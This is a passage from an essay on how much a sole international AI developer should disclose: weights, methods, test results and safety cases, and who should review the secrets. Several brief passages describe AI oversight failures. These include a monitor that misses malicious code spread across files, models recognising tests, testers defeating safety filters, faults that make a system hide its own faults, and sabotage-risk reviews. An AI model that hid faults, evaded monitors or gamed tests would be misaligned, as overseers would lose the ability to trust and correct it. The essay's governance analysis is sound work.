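Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which considers each kind of openness separately. He worried most about openness about science and source code, because it would bring competitors closer together. If the leading team needs another six months to make a finished model controllable, a less careful rival that has all its methods can overtake it during the pause. For a sole developer, the rivals would be illegal projects and countries outside the treaty.

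He considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. Outside criticism should help work on safety more than work on abilities, because developers can measure a model's abilities but can more easily fool themselves about its safety. He generally welcomed openness about goals and governance because it builds trust. Openness about abilities would help society prepare but might intensify a race. Krakovna (2016) discussed an early version of the paper in *Clopen AI* and noted a justified fear of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. Secrecy about those values would make this concentration harder to challenge.

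When Bostrom wrote, the leading companies published much of their research. Later authors have had more capable models to consider. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that releasing weights has allowed outside oversight and spread control over AI, but warns that the potential for misuse is growing. Bostrom also approved of openness about safety techniques, but that view needs the exception that Charnock and colleagues make for the details of monitoring systems.

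Under the NSABB's framework for risky papers, reviewers ask whether someone could misuse the information or learn of a vulnerability from it, and how soon. A public developer should also ask what outsiders would lose if it withheld the information.

The case for secrecy is clearest for a model's weights, since the developer could never recall them once they were out. Publishing algorithmic secrets would help fewer people, mainly states and companies that can afford to train large models, and others may well discover the same methods anyway. Withholding them would also prevent outside scientists from criticising the methods or predicting how quickly the next model would improve.

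A test question about making a pathogen more infectious can contain part of the answer. Other questions are harmless, but once they are public they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise that they are being tested or pass without having the skill. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before. A developer could publish questions it no longer uses.

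Elicitation techniques are the instructions, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out a dangerous ability. They are more sensitive because anyone with a similar model could try them at once. But if the developer reveals nothing about them, a low score may mean only that the testers did not try very hard. The developer could at least publish how many hours the testers worked, how much computing power they used, and what kinds of tools they had.

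Publishing test scores gives the public useful warnings at little risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The public learns a great deal from that result, but a novice would learn almost nothing from it about how to make such a weapon.

Incident reports help other operators avoid the same failure, though they may also help a copycat until the developer has repaired the fault. Organisations can publish totals even for very dangerous work, as biology shows. The National Academies' 2017 report says that from 2004 to 2010, American laboratories handling the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins had 11 laboratory-acquired infections among roughly 10,000 researchers. There were no reported thefts, and one of 3,412 shipments was lost. The report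 also records complaints that strict reporting rules discouraged staff from sharing near misses, so a developer that punished every reported mistake might have little to publish.

The goals and rules trained into a model matter to everyone it affects. If a developer had trained its model to favour the United States in trade disputes, for example, other countries would want to know. Someone could search published rules for gaps, but they could find many of those gaps by using the model anyway.

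Records of who decided what are the least useful to an attacker, except for any technical passages they contain and the names of people a spy might bribe or threaten. They are also the hardest to replace. Another laboratory may rediscover a training method, but nobody can find out through technical research who approved the use of a dangerous model if the developer withholds or deletes the minutes.

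The table gives a starting point for each item. Most of the times in the third column are rough estimates because nobody has measured them.

| Information | Who could do harm with it | When others would have it anyway | What outsiders lose without it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with enough computers | Never exactly, but a rival might train an equal model within months or years | The chance to test and study the model themselves | Withhold |
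| Algorithmic secrets | States and companies with many chips | Often within months, sometimes years | Scientific criticism and better forecasts | Withhold while they give an advantage |
| Test questions | Weapon-makers, in a few cases; developers who train models to pass | Experts could write similar ones in weeks | A way to judge how hard the test was | Publish harmless questions after use |
| Elicitation techniques | Anyone with a similar model | Days to months | Evidence that the testers tried hard | Publish the effort, withhold working instructions |
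| Test scores | Thieves choosing a target; governments tempted to race | Soon after release, but perhaps never for an internal model | Warning of what the model can do | Publish, if necessary as a range |
| Safety cases | Attackers facing the same safeguards | Parts may emerge through outside testing | The reasons for thinking the model safe | Publish the argument, withhold unrepaired weaknesses |
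| Incident reports | Copycats, until the repair | When someone finds the same fault | Lessons for others and a record of failures | Publish totals at once and details after repair |
| Goals and rules | People looking for gaps | Partly, by using the model | Knowledge of whom the model serves | Publish |
| Records of decisions | Spies looking for staff to bribe or threaten | Never, except through a leak or investigation | Knowledge of who knew about a danger and what they did | Publish without names of junior staff or technical secrets |

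### Hard cases

A safety case may have to describe a weakness that the developer claims to have fixed. Suppose a developer discovers that its monitoring system misses malicious code if the model spreads it across several files. The developer improves the monitor and writes that it now catches nearly every attempt. Readers have to know about the weakness to judge the repair, but an attacker who learns of it can look for the same weakness in other monitors or try a variation of the technique against the improved one.

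Software companies often repair a fault before describing it. An AI developer could do the same, but would find it harder to know when a repair was complete. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer's assurance that it has fixed a problem is therefore weak evidence. The developer could immediately publish the type of weakness and the results of testing the repair, then add the full description once every system with the same flaw had been repaired. Until then, most readers would have to rely on someone who had seen the full description.

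Publishing a model's scores may alarm other governments even if the scores are useless to criminals. If the sole developer announced that its model could do most of its researchers' work, a country outside the project might conclude that it had only months to catch up. That country might then start an illegal training run or try to steal the weights.

Secrecy might not prevent the race, since foreign intelligence services can see new data centres and hear rumours from staff. A government that knows only that the developer is hiding something may assume the worst. Companies already take some of the risk of publishing. Anthropic published Claude Mythos Preview's test results, including a large advance in hacking, while withholding the model from general release. To justify secrecy, a sole developer should have to say which country it expects to react, and how. A general fear that somebody might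 race is close to the hypothetical harm that the Court of Justice rejected in *In 't Veld*, but evidence that a particular government has reserved chips and is waiting for a reason to use them would be much stronger.

The table also treats each item separately, although facts that are harmless on their own can be harmful when combined. Suppose the developer publishes the amount of computing used to train two models in one report and their test scores in another. A reader can combine these figures and calculate that the second model learned far more from each unit of computing. This reveals that the developer has found a better training method and roughly how much better it is, although neither report includes this information.

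Biologists have argued about similar combinations. A 2005 paper modelled what would happen if someone put botulinum toxin into the milk supply. It involved no laboratory work, but Michael Imperiale and David Relman, who co-wrote the editorial, told the National Academies that it was an important case because data-driven studies like it seldom go through a security review. Scientists later made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published their method. *A Holistic Assessment* argues that the method was not a recipe for smallpox, that much of the information was already public, and that the paper would help only experienced people. This is a reasonable answer to fears about amateurs, but not to fears about state weapons programmes, which employ experienced people.

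Almost any fact could be dangerous in combination with some other fact, so a developer could use the combination argument to withhold everything, even a canteen menu that shows how many people work the night shift. A reviewer should ask the developer to identify the other facts, say whether an adversary is likely to have them, and explain what they would reveal together. The developer often could not explain this in public, because the explanation would put the pieces together for an adversary.

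The developer would also need to keep track of what it had already released. If one office answered a request for training costs and another published the test scores, both might miss that the two could be dangerous together. A single register of disclosures would help, and the developer could use its own models to search it for dangerous combinations before each new disclosure. Its adversaries could also use AI to search the published documents for such combinations.

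## Whether a sole developer should work in secret

Rules about which facts to publish help outsiders only if they know there is something to ask for. The journalist could request the report on the hacking tests because she had heard about it. If the sole developer had told nobody about the model, the journalist would have had no report to describe in her request, and neither the harm test nor the deadlines would have helped her. A developer that wants secrecy therefore has to decide whether to hide only how its models work or also that they exist.

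### Shallow and deep secrets

Information is a shallow secret when ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding it and can roughly guess what it is. It is a deep secret when a small group of similar officials conceals its existence, so that nobody else can examine it or influence what they do with it. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, adapted this distinction to governments from a sociologist's work on disputes between private parties.

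Most government secrets lie somewhere between these extremes. Pozen measures depth by how many people know of a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. In his main example, the CIA plots to assassinate a foreign prime minister. A handful of Justice Department lawyers who heard of the plot could change its course, because the plot is illegal and their job is to enforce the law. By the same measure, a model known to three hundred of the developer's engineers could be a deeper secret than one known to only thirty people, if those thirty include inspectors from several governments.

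A secret's depth also depends on how broadly one describes it. Americans in the Second World War expected their government to be developing new weapons, but hardly any could have expected an atomic bomb. Likewise, everyone would know that the sole developer was training AI models, but they might not suspect that its latest model had begun to do most of its researchers' work.

Pozen accepts that deep secrecy is sometimes useful. Health officials who discover an unknown virus may want to study it before they alarm anyone, and an AI developer might want to stay silent while power companies repair a weakness that its model has found. But people who keep a deep secret hear no objections from outside, so they are more likely to fall into groupthink. An unhappy insider also has few people to complain to, which may make a dramatic leak more likely. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, exposed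 a secret surveillance programme under President George W. Bush by telephoning The New York Times. Pozen's case is mostly theoretical, and he explains that it would be hard to test because researchers can study only the deep secrets that have come out.

Access laws and courts work badly against deep secrets because somebody has to make a request or sue. Pozen prefers rules that require officials to disclose what kinds of things they are doing, why, and under what legal authority, but let them keep the details secret. He also mentions Sweden's practice of listing official documents in a register. The EU has registers too, but they can leave out sensitive documents. A sole developer could do better by listing every large model it trains, with the date, the kinds of tests it ran and the names of the managers responsible. Journalists could use these entries to work out what to ask for, and thieves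 would learn very little from them.

### The argument for secrecy

In an early email, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He worried that somebody else might use the shared science to build an unsafe system. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the email on his blog.

The argument that a sole developer should work in secret has four premises: published methods would reach covert projects, those projects would be dangerous, secrecy could keep the methods from them, and losing oversight would do less harm than letting those projects get the methods.

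Published methods would be valuable to a covert project. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is almost a threefold gain each year. A covert project with 100,000 chips that obtained a year's improvements would gain about as much as if it had smuggled in another 180,000 chips.

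A real project would probably gain less. Some improvements come from better training data, which a published paper does not include, and others may help only at a scale that a hidden project cannot reach. Its staff might also discover some of the methods on their own. The premise is still plausible, because methods are much easier to smuggle than chips.

How dangerous a covert project would be depends on how many chips it could hide and how far behind it was. A hidden team could catch up during a safety pause, and it would have no safety case or inspectors. But a treaty that tracked chips well might leave such a team with too few to matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published a detailed plan for slowing AI down, has tried to model this. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially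 uncertain.

Secrecy also has to work, and methods are harder to guard than model weights. A developer can keep the weights on a few secure machines, but methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways in which an adversary could obtain a developer's methods. The experts they consulted thought human spying and staff mistakes were highly feasible routes for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

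Their report nevertheless calls the problem "not intractable". It describes five levels of protection, and the first two are close to good practice that many AI companies may already follow. The top two could require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. A sole developer backed by governments could get the official help these levels may require. It would still have to split its researchers into compartments, so they would catch fewer of each other's mistakes.

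Experts disagree about whether an international project would leak more than a national one. Bostrom expects an international staff to leak, whereas Belfield argues that a joint project by the United States and its allies could be more secure than projects led by technology companies or single states. Belfield's project would start with allies only, so the two are partly discussing different organisations. Even if secrecy kept a method from a covert project for only two years, that might give the developer enough time to finish its safety work.

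The premise about oversight is the weakest. Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that few citizens could assess a training method, and that member governments could send in experts to assess it. This reply is good if the developer keeps only its methods secret, but much less convincing if nobody outside is allowed to learn what the model can do or read the case for its safety.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

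Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, used to think openness about advanced AI was bad for humanity. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), he explained why he had changed his mind. He was writing about American companies, but most of his argument also applies to an international body.

He guessed that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to wait longer once they had AGI, while they used it to speed up their own research. Their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government order to stop.

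Kokotajlo expects that under such secrecy only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. This second group might have to decide, for example, whether to spend a lot of time and money on a redesign that made the model's thinking easier to monitor but the model less capable. The officials would be reluctant to consult outside experts because any of those experts could leak.

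He compares this with the Manhattan Project, when physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and decided that it was safe. He thinks an AI project would have similar arguments, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. He is particularly concerned about faults that cause a system to hide those same faults. One such fault could be catastrophic once people have given a very capable system wide access and responsibility. He concludes that the most likely result of secret development is a superhuman system with the wrong goals and a small group of people who believe its goals are right.

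A secret project can still have many people checking its work. The Manhattan Project was both secret and huge, and a sole developer could assign five hundred vetted scientists to safety. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, but this is a guess, and many of the extra people would repeat one another's work.

Some direct evidence suggests that a larger group notices more. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by an evaluator at METR and published in Planned Obsolescence, describes how the organisation prepared a report on the risk that AI companies might lose control of their models. For several months, only a very small group at METR could see everything the companies had supplied. When the companies had finished their redactions and the group could talk to more colleagues, many new considerations came up. This is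 one person's account, but the small group already consisted of outside specialists, who should have been better critics than a developer's own staff.

Kokotajlo's next concern is that even if the system has the goals its makers intended, the few people who control it could use it to take over their country, and later the world. They might also abuse it in smaller ways. For example, if they were afraid of going on trial for their earlier reckless decisions, they might ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

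Several readers who commented on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that openness would prevent a concentration of power. One argued that whoever chooses the system's goals will hold the power, however much the public knows, and that no existing procedure could let humanity as a whole choose them. This is a strong objection to the hope that openness would spread power widely, but Kokotajlo claims only that a takeover is less likely if the rest of society can see what is happening. That seems right as long as people find out early enough to vote, sue or strike before the system makes its owners unassailable.

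Telling a government would not solve the problem either. Kokotajlo thinks even the most selfish project leaders would want to bring the president in early, because a president who already knew about the project would regard an employee who later exposed it as a traitor. The founding governments of a sole developer could be drawn in similarly, since they would share its secrets, its profits and the blame.

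Finally, Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would fail to keep information from the people it was meant to exclude. He notes that Stalin, who had spies in the Manhattan Project, knew more about it than Congress did. He expects the Chinese government to learn about an American AGI through spies too, while the American public knows nothing.

One famous failure does not show that every secret project will fail. Some rivals are companies rather than states, and a commenter pointed out that American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union did. The argument also applies less to training methods than to a model's existence. A foreign intelligence service could probably learn that a powerful model existed and roughly what it could do, but it would find it harder to obtain every method used to train it. Hiding the model's existence may therefore mainly keep the public from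 knowing about it, though hiding the methods may still slow a rival down.

### His change of mind and the compromise

Kokotajlo used to fear that openness would start an intense race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone, and that only an international agreement could slow them down. He also thinks he underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He had hoped good people would build AGI first, but now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even they would be tempted to abuse their position.

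He had also thought of openness too simply, as a choice between releasing everything and releasing nothing. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and can criticise the people in charge, scientists can study the systems and challenge the safety case, and terrorists do not get the weights.

In practice, a company whose models reached a certain level of ability would publish its best internal test scores. It would let at least ten thousand outside researchers use its internal models under heavy monitoring. It would publish a safety case and keep it up to date, and its employees could criticise it in public without asking permission.

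The commenters mainly objected that this would help competitors. Good scores show which line of research is working and make it easier to raise money for it, and researchers with access could train a rival model on the answers they received. Another commenter replied that monitoring and the small number of users would limit misuse. Neither side had measured how much a competitor would gain. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his argument and is even less confident in any particular set of policies.

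### What AI researchers expect

Other researchers share part of his forecast. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer, such as that it would vary between companies. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use.

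These numbers cannot represent the whole field. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, some of them recommended by earlier participants, and an AI model sorted the transcripts into categories. Most participants used "internal" to mean hidden from the public, not necessarily from the government.

Twelve interviewees mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors as a reason for secrecy. Ten thought that a company would rather use its scarce computing power for its own research than for customers, and six mentioned the danger of spreading the technology. As reasons against secrecy, ten said that companies have to release products to satisfy investors and earn revenue, and seven thought that governments might step in.

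A monopoly would remove the most common reason for keeping a model internal, but it would also weaken the most common reason for releasing one, because an organisation with state funding and no rivals can wait longer for revenue. The developer would still have to divide its computers between customers and research. It might therefore keep its best models internal for long periods without intending to be secretive, because nothing forced it to release them.

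### The atomic plan of 1946

The nearest precedent for a sole developer, a plan for international control of atomic energy that the United States government published in March 1946, dealt with the same question. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations (Barnard et al., 1946). It would have exclusive charge of the dangerous work, such as producing material for bombs, while countries and companies could do the safe work themselves.

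The authority would have to know its subject thoroughly, and under the plan the nations of the world must be "thoroughly informed at all times" about its operations. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would supervise it by controlling its budget and conducting investigations, much as committees of Congress supervise American agencies. The authority would recruit its staff from many countries, and it would spread its plants around the world so that no country gained a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory.

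The United States had a monopoly on much of the knowledge about atomic energy, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed releasing it in stages. The countries negotiating the treaty would first get enough theory to understand the problem. Once the authority existed, it would receive all the information it needed for each job as it took that job on. If it began with uranium mining, it would need everything about mining, but the details of weapons design could wait until it was ready to do weapons research.

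*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* required negotiators in the first stage to know the field well enough "to recognize that no relevant or significant matters have been withheld". In Pozen's terms, the United States could keep shallow secrets from the other countries for a time, but not deep ones. To see how much the United States would have to disclose, the report compared the necessary facts with a list that a committee of leading wartime scientists had drawn up. Many of these facts were already public, and the committee wanted to release others at once. The rest made up about a third of the items that the committee thought the country should eventually release for its own security.

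The Acheson-Lilienthal Report admitted that a country acting in bad faith could use the early disclosures to build its own bomb sooner. It said the time saved might be negligible or might be a year or so, and that nobody could estimate it reliably without knowing that country's plans. The report accepted the risk because the American monopoly would end anyway, and because the United States would keep its factories and bombs during the transition. American safety would depend on these "material things" and less and less on other people's ignorance. Once the plan was fully in force, there would be no more secrets about atomic energy.

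The American proposal for controlling atomic energy never came into force. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. Under the proposal, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it objected to losing its veto and to intrusive inspection. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never agreed on it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

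Historians still disagree about whether Stalin, who was already building a bomb, would have accepted any version of the plan for international control of atomic energy. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about who had to give up what first, so the plan's failure is little evidence of whether an authority that kept its members fully informed could have worked. But it suggests that a country with a lead in AI would find it hard to disclose its methods before it was sure of the controls.

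The plan was also confident in openness partly because a country that knew all the theory would still have needed many years of industrial work to build a bomb. Using a published AI training method requires mainly chips. If a treaty controlled chips as tightly as the authority would have controlled uranium, a sole developer could safely publish a great deal. If the controls on chips were weak, the developer would have to keep more of its methods secret. Model weights raise a separate problem because a thief can copy them without anyone noticing, whereas the seizure of a uranium plant would have immediately alerted other countries.

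### Four regimes for an AI treaty

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. Several companies would keep developing AI under the two governments' joint supervision. The plan compares four transparency regimes, the first three of which allow new models.

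| Regime | What leaves the research data centres | Authors' guess at the share of new methods that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and documents, which anyone may read | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, and researchers when they go home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | No reports and no people | 14% |
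| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nothing, because there is no new research | None given |

Under all three regimes that allow research, finished model weights also go to separate data centres that serve the public. The paper describes direct use of the latest models as perhaps the most important kind of transparency. It favours both keeping this access and protecting the weights from the best-equipped foreign spies.

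Total research transparency would let anyone rent computers in the research data centres and run experiments on a model while it was still in training. Nobody, including the researchers, could look directly at the weights, which would remain in a closed database with some of the training data.

Filtered transparency puts the researchers and their computers inside a guarded boundary with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors write reports, and the two governments decide what to remove before publishing them. The researchers can go home, and the authors expect most leaks to come from what the researchers remember. Algorithmic security prevents these leaks by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communications. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditors almost completely, since the auditors could not tell anyone outside what they had seen.

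The percentages are very rough. The authors say they are not security experts and would welcome estimates from people who are. The figures also do not show how soon a method would leak, which matters a great deal when a method may be out of date within two years.

Taken at face value, these estimates make filtered transparency look like a poor compromise. It would hide most of the research from the public, yet nearly half of the new methods would still leak. Algorithmic security would protect much more, and the difference grows over time. Suppose methods kept improving at the old rate of about threefold a year, and a covert project received the estimated share of each year's progress. After five years, leaks alone would have made its chips about 40 times as productive under total transparency, 13 times under filtered transparency, and twice under algorithmic security. These numbers are an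 illustration, since the treaty would deliberately slow the discovery of new methods. That slowdown is the proposal's main answer to leaks, because there would be fewer dangerous methods to steal.

They still prefer total transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Officials would have to decide which abilities and training methods were too dangerous. If only companies and a few auditors could see the evidence, the officials would depend on advice from the firms they were regulating. With open research, any scientist could check a safety case. Companies would also have less reason to look for risky new methods, because their competitors would see the results immediately. If someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to a company or a government, the public records would show it.

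The METR evaluator writing in Planned Obsolescence supports open research for a practical reason. METR had to justify in advance each piece of information it wanted to publish, which left little room to discover a danger nobody had thought of. With open research, outsiders would not have to know beforehand which question to ask. Pozen criticizes access requests for requiring this knowledge, and METR had the same problem even though the companies were cooperating.

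The plan acknowledges some serious drawbacks. Covert projects would learn more methods. A company might avoid research that could make it look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour, because it could no longer hide the results. Leading companies would lose their main advantage over competitors, and much of the US government would dislike showing its research to China. The METR evaluator calls total transparency "a very tall order" and expects the world to settle for outside auditors and less openness.

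### One megabyte a second

If anyone can request information from a data centre, a thief might try to smuggle the model weights out among ordinary files. The plan would therefore limit the total data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte a second. Users would bid for this capacity in a continuous auction, and the system would copy whatever left into a free public database.

Suppose a model's weights fill five terabytes, or five million megabytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 58 days to move them out and would have to win every auction in that time. With a tenth of the capacity, the theft would take about 19 months, and with a hundredth, nearly 16 years. The stolen pieces would also sit in a public database the whole time, where somebody might notice them.

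The limit is weaker if the thief can compress the file. Shrinking the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the 58 days to about two weeks, though the model would lose some quality. The developer would therefore need to monitor traffic for anything unusual as well as cap it.

The same speed limit does almost nothing to protect methods. A description of a new training technique may be smaller than a tenth of a megabyte, so it could leave in a fraction of a second. The authors accept this because they intend to publish most methods anyway under total transparency. A sole developer that wanted to publish its test results but keep its methods secret would need people to read the outgoing data, because a speed limit would only protect the weights.

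### Which premises change with one developer

*AI 2040* assumes several companies in at least two countries, and some of its best arguments for openness depend on that assumption. It argues that publishing methods would help weaker companies catch up, so that nobody gains too much power. Under a monopoly like the one Forethought proposes, anyone who used those methods for a large training run without permission would be breaking the treaty, so helping others catch up would become a danger. Openness would also not be needed to stop companies from racing for secret methods, because the treaty would already have ended the race.

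The argument for keeping methods secret is stronger when there is only one developer. Researchers could not take what they knew to a lawful competitor, which would make secrecy easier to maintain. But nine founding governments would have legitimate access to much of the project, and a government that planned to leave could quietly copy the methods first. Some people might even welcome such copying, because if the only organisation that knew how to build advanced AI went wrong, there would be no replacement.

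Kokotajlo's concerns also become more serious with a sole developer. The METR evaluator thinks that researchers at competing companies have the most relevant knowledge and the best incentives to expose a developer that breaks the rules. Without competitors, the critics would have to be auditors inside the security boundary or scientists with access to the models. The treaty would also concentrate power in the developer from the beginning. A board of nine governments offers more protection than a company's management, but less if one government holds 52% of the votes.

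Hiding what a model can do is harder to justify when no lawful competitor could benefit from knowing. Publishing test scores might still alarm other governments, but their intelligence services would be better able than any journalist to discover the scores. Secrecy would most reliably keep this information from the citizens of the founding countries, on whose behalf the developer would be working.

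A short period of secrecy could still be reasonable while engineers repaired a weakness that a new model had found. The developer's charter could allow it to keep a new model's existence secret for perhaps 30 days, as long as it told independent inspectors on the first day. Without a fixed limit, managers could extend the secrecy whenever the model found another weakness, and a capable model might keep finding them.

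## Scrutiny by people cleared to see the secrets

An inspector who learned of a secret model on its first day could read the test report, question the staff and publish a conclusion, such as that the safeguards are adequate or that the managers ignored a warning. She could not tell the public what the model can do, so the public would have to rely on her judgement without seeing the evidence. Members of parliament, ombudsmen, private auditors and judges sometimes review secret material in this way.

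A cleared reviewer's conclusion is worth little unless she has full access, because a developer that selects her documents can steer her findings. She also needs enough skill and time to understand what she reads, and an income and career that do not depend on the people she reviews. She must be free to disagree in public, or at least to say that the developer kept something from her. Under the strictest research regime in *AI 2040*, auditors could not communicate with anyone outside the site. Somebody must also have the power to act on what she finds, or the developer can wait for the criticism to die down.

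These conditions are hard to meet all at once. The people who best understand advanced AI have often worked for the companies that build it, and a reviewer who has seen more secrets has to be more careful about what she publishes.

### Members of parliament

Members of parliament are obvious people to read secrets on the public's behalf, because voters elect them partly to supervise the executive. Under a 2002 agreement, the Council can share sensitive documents on security and defence with the European Parliament's President and a special committee of five members. A 2014 agreement covers most of the Council's other classified documents and lets members see them if they need them for their work. Members may not quote the documents in a public debate, and a government that supplied a document can use originator control to keep it from them.

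If the Council held an AI test report as a defence document, a handful of the Parliament's 720 members might read it. The others would have to vote on the advice of colleagues who could not give their reasons. Even those few might need an expert to help them understand a log of simulated break-ins, and the expert would need a clearance too. Members do not always see the full text. In January 2021, the Commission let them read its vaccine contract with CureVac in a reading room, but only after blacking out parts of it.

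The Parliament does have power. In February 2010 it voted down the first agreement on giving the US Treasury European banking data, the subject of the legal opinion that Sophie in 't Veld had requested. It can also refuse to approve a budget and can dismiss the whole Commission.

Elected reviewers can do more with more staff and better access, as the US Senate's intelligence committee showed when it investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after 2001. Its staff worked through more than six million pages, and in December 2014 the committee published a highly critical summary of some 500 pages. The full report is still secret. During the investigation, CIA employees improperly searched computers that the committee's staff were using. The work took more than five years, which would be far too slow for overseeing an AI developer.

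A sole developer outside the EU would have no parliament of its own. The legislatures of the nine founding countries could question their governments, but Forethought's draft treaty gives those governments no express right to documents. People in the rest of the world would have no elected representatives to review the developer's work.

### An ombudsman who reads withheld documents

When an EU institution refuses to release a document, the European Ombudsman can ask for it, and her staff read it in confidence, as they did with X's risk report. She does not work for the institution and can say publicly that its refusal was wrong.

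An academic researcher asked the Commission in November 2024 for its exchanges about online child sexual abuse with an American organisation and with Europol, the EU's police agency. The Commission withheld three of the 14 documents and parts of the others, partly on public security grounds. He asked it to reconsider and got no answer. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's implicit refusal to give public access* describes how the Ombudsman, Anjinho, set a deadline of 15 September 2025 and warned that she would inspect the documents if the Commission missed it. The Commission missed the deadline, so her team asked for copies.

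The Commission replied in March 2026, more than five months late. It released at least part of every document and no longer claimed that disclosure would harm its decision-making. The researcher did not contest the remaining redactions, so Anjinho closed the case without ruling on the security claim. The inspection may have encouraged the Commission to release more. But her decision does not assess the redacted passages, so outsiders must still rely on the Commission's claim that they are sensitive.

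A foreign government can stop an ombudsman from reading a document. In 't Veld asked Europol for a report by European data protection authorities on Europol's role in the banking data agreement. Europol refused because the report contained American information and the United States objected to its release. When Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, asked to inspect the report, the United States refused that too. She closed the case in 2014 and asked the Parliament whether it was acceptable for an agreement with a foreign government to keep her from doing her job.

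A sole developer with nine founders could face the same problem whenever a founder contributed to a test report. Its treaty could avoid this by specifying that any state that supplies information automatically agrees to let the cleared reviewers read it. An AI ombudsman would also need technical staff, and would need to check some withheld documents at random, because people can complain only about documents they already suspect exist.

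### Private auditors

AI companies increasingly invite outside specialists to examine their models and safety practices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a full audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They would look at the whole organisation, including internal deployment and how computing power is divided, and would review records of decisions and interview staff.

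Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current work at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A determined company could therefore deceive its auditors today and still pass.

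To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. These safeguards would have to be stricter under a monopoly, because an audit firm that lost the sole developer's business would have no other developer to audit. Member states could pay a fixed fee in advance and let a body outside the developer choose the auditor.

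Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they stand to gain from more auditing. But there is independent evidence that access helps. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways to defeat the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

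The paper proposes that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full audit report, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. The journalist would gain an informed opinion on whether to believe the developer, but she would still depend on the auditor being free to say what was missing.

### METR and the redactions

METR has published several reviews that show how this freedom works in practice. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of a model committing sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of an internal review, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees.

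METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For each redaction, METR judged whether Anthropic had accurately described its reasons, whether it had fairly balanced them against the public's interest, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

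Anthropic had said that four of the redactions protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR thought that the last also protected the company's own operational security and that Anthropic should have said so in the label. It found that disclosing any of the five passages in full would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving public understanding, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm to itself. The Commission never gave the public an assessment like this in the X case.

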